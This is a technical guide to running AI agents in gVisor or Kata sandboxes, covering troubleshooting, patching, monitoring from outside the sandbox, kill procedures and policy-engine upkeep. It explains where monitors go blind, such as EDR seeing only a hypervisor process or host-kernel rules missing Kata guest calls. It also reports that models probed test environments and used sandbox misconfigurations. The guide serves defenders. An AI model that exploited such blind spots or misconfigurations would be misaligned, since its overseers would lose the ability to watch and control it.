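If a pod stays in the Pending state, Kubernetes may have found no suitable node. `kubectl describe pod` shows the reason. Red Hat's *troubleshooting runtime class* lists two common causes: the pod names a RuntimeClass that doesn't exist, or the nodes lack the Kata runtime. For Kata, the operator should also check that the node has `/dev/kvm`, the file through which programs use KVM. If a rented machine lacks it, the operator can switch to a machine type that supports nested virtualisation or use gVisor instead.

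Missing security updates cause no symptoms, so the operator needs a list of versions to compare with new advisories. The list includes the host kernel, plus `runsc` for gVisor or the guest kernel and virtual machine monitor for Kata. A sandbox that is running or waiting in a warm pool keeps the version it started with, so after each update the operator should empty the pool and replace any long-running sandboxes.

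Debugging is harder in a sandbox because familiar tools stop working. According to the Agent Sandbox project, port forwarding, the usual way for a developer to connect to a program in a pod, doesn't work directly with gVisor or Kata. The project instead provides the Sandbox Router, a proxy that sends each request to the sandbox named in a header. Since one router can reach every sandbox, the operator should restrict who can connect to it. A debugger on the host is little help because it shows gVisor's Sentry or the virtual machine monitor rather than the script. gVisor can log each system call the script makes, but logging slows the program and may record private data, so it is best used on a test copy.

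An unsupported system call under gVisor often produces the error "Function not implemented". It can also make a program hang or, like Tencent's `tmux`, keep a processor busy while doing nothing. If the same task works under `runc`, gVisor's system-call log may show which call is responsible. A newer gVisor release may support that call, and if it doesn't, the operator can move the task to Kata.

GPU problems tend to appear after a driver update, when programs can't find the node's GPU. gVisor supports only certain versions of NVIDIA's driver, so the operator should pin the driver version and test each new combination of gVisor and driver before installing it widely. With Kata, the operator should first check that the virtual machine monitor supports GPU passthrough. GPU access exposes more of the host in both systems, so sandboxes that use GPUs are better kept on separate nodes.

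### Monitoring a sandbox from outside

Many companies require endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors computers for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. The isolation that contains Claude also keeps the security software out, so EDR shows only a single hypervisor process, and a lack of alerts doesn't show that there was no attack. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not live monitoring and advises other developers to plan early for this conversation with security teams.

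Server monitoring can also miss what sandboxed code does. Podala Narasimha recommends Tetragon and Falco, which monitor system calls from the kernel, and gives a Tetragon rule that kills any sandboxed process that opens a service-account token. However, the design also runs those sandboxes in gVisor or Kata. Under Kata, the script's request to open a file goes to the guest kernel, so a rule in the host kernel wouldn't detect it. Under gVisor, the host kernel receives the Sentry's calls, which may not match the rule. An operator should test such a rule by triggering it before relying on it. gVisor can send its own system call records to Falco. With Kata, the operator can run a monitor in the guest, but code that takes over the guest kernel could switch it off.

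The gateway and the network proxy are better places to watch, because every permitted request passes through them and the script can't edit their logs. Podala Narasimha considers a sudden rise in refused requests a strong sign that someone is trying to redirect the agent.

Anthropic's experience is also a reason to keep good network records. To find where Claude had reached the internet by mistake, the company first used AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A log of outgoing connections, kept outside the sandbox, could have shown much sooner where Claude had reached the internet.

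Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live monitor that the company has since added. This classifier looks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors that read transcripts from recent evaluations found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

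When an alert comes, the operator needs a quick way to stop the agent. Podala Narasimha suggests one rehearsed procedure that revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions at the gateway, cuts off its network and shuts down its pods. Revoking the identity should be enough to stop further actions if the gateway is the only way out of the sandbox.

### The upkeep of in-process checks

In-process checks avoid most of this work. They don't interfere with GPUs, and ordinary debuggers can inspect everything. Operators only have to update the hashes and policies when the software changes.

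After each new release of Microsoft's toolkit or of Python, someone has to generate a new manifest for the IntegrityVerifier. Staff who routinely regenerate the manifest whenever verification fails will eventually approve a change they should have investigated. It is safer to have the build system create the manifest from a reviewed release, and to stop the deployment if the manifest is missing.

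Policy mistakes are harder to notice than runtime mistakes. A pod that names a missing runtime won't start, but an agent with no policies loaded runs normally, and the toolkit allows all its actions. The operator can check the setup with `agt doctor` and `agt audit`. Each time the agent starts, the operator can also send the engine a request it must refuse, and shut the agent down if the engine allows it.

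Rules can also stop matching after a harmless change, such as renaming a tool. Besides strict mode, Microsoft recommends rules that match patterns of names. It also warns that agent identities in its software begin with `did:mesh` in Python and .NET but with `did:agentmesh` in TypeScript, Rust and Go, so a rule written for one group won't match the other. The rules need the same care if the policy engine moves to a gateway.

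Microsoft also says that the toolkit neither observes nor revokes credentials that an agent keeps from one task to the next. An operator can largely close this gap by keeping the agent's keys in a proxy and giving each task a new sandbox, as in the set-up above, because the agent then has few credentials to carry over.
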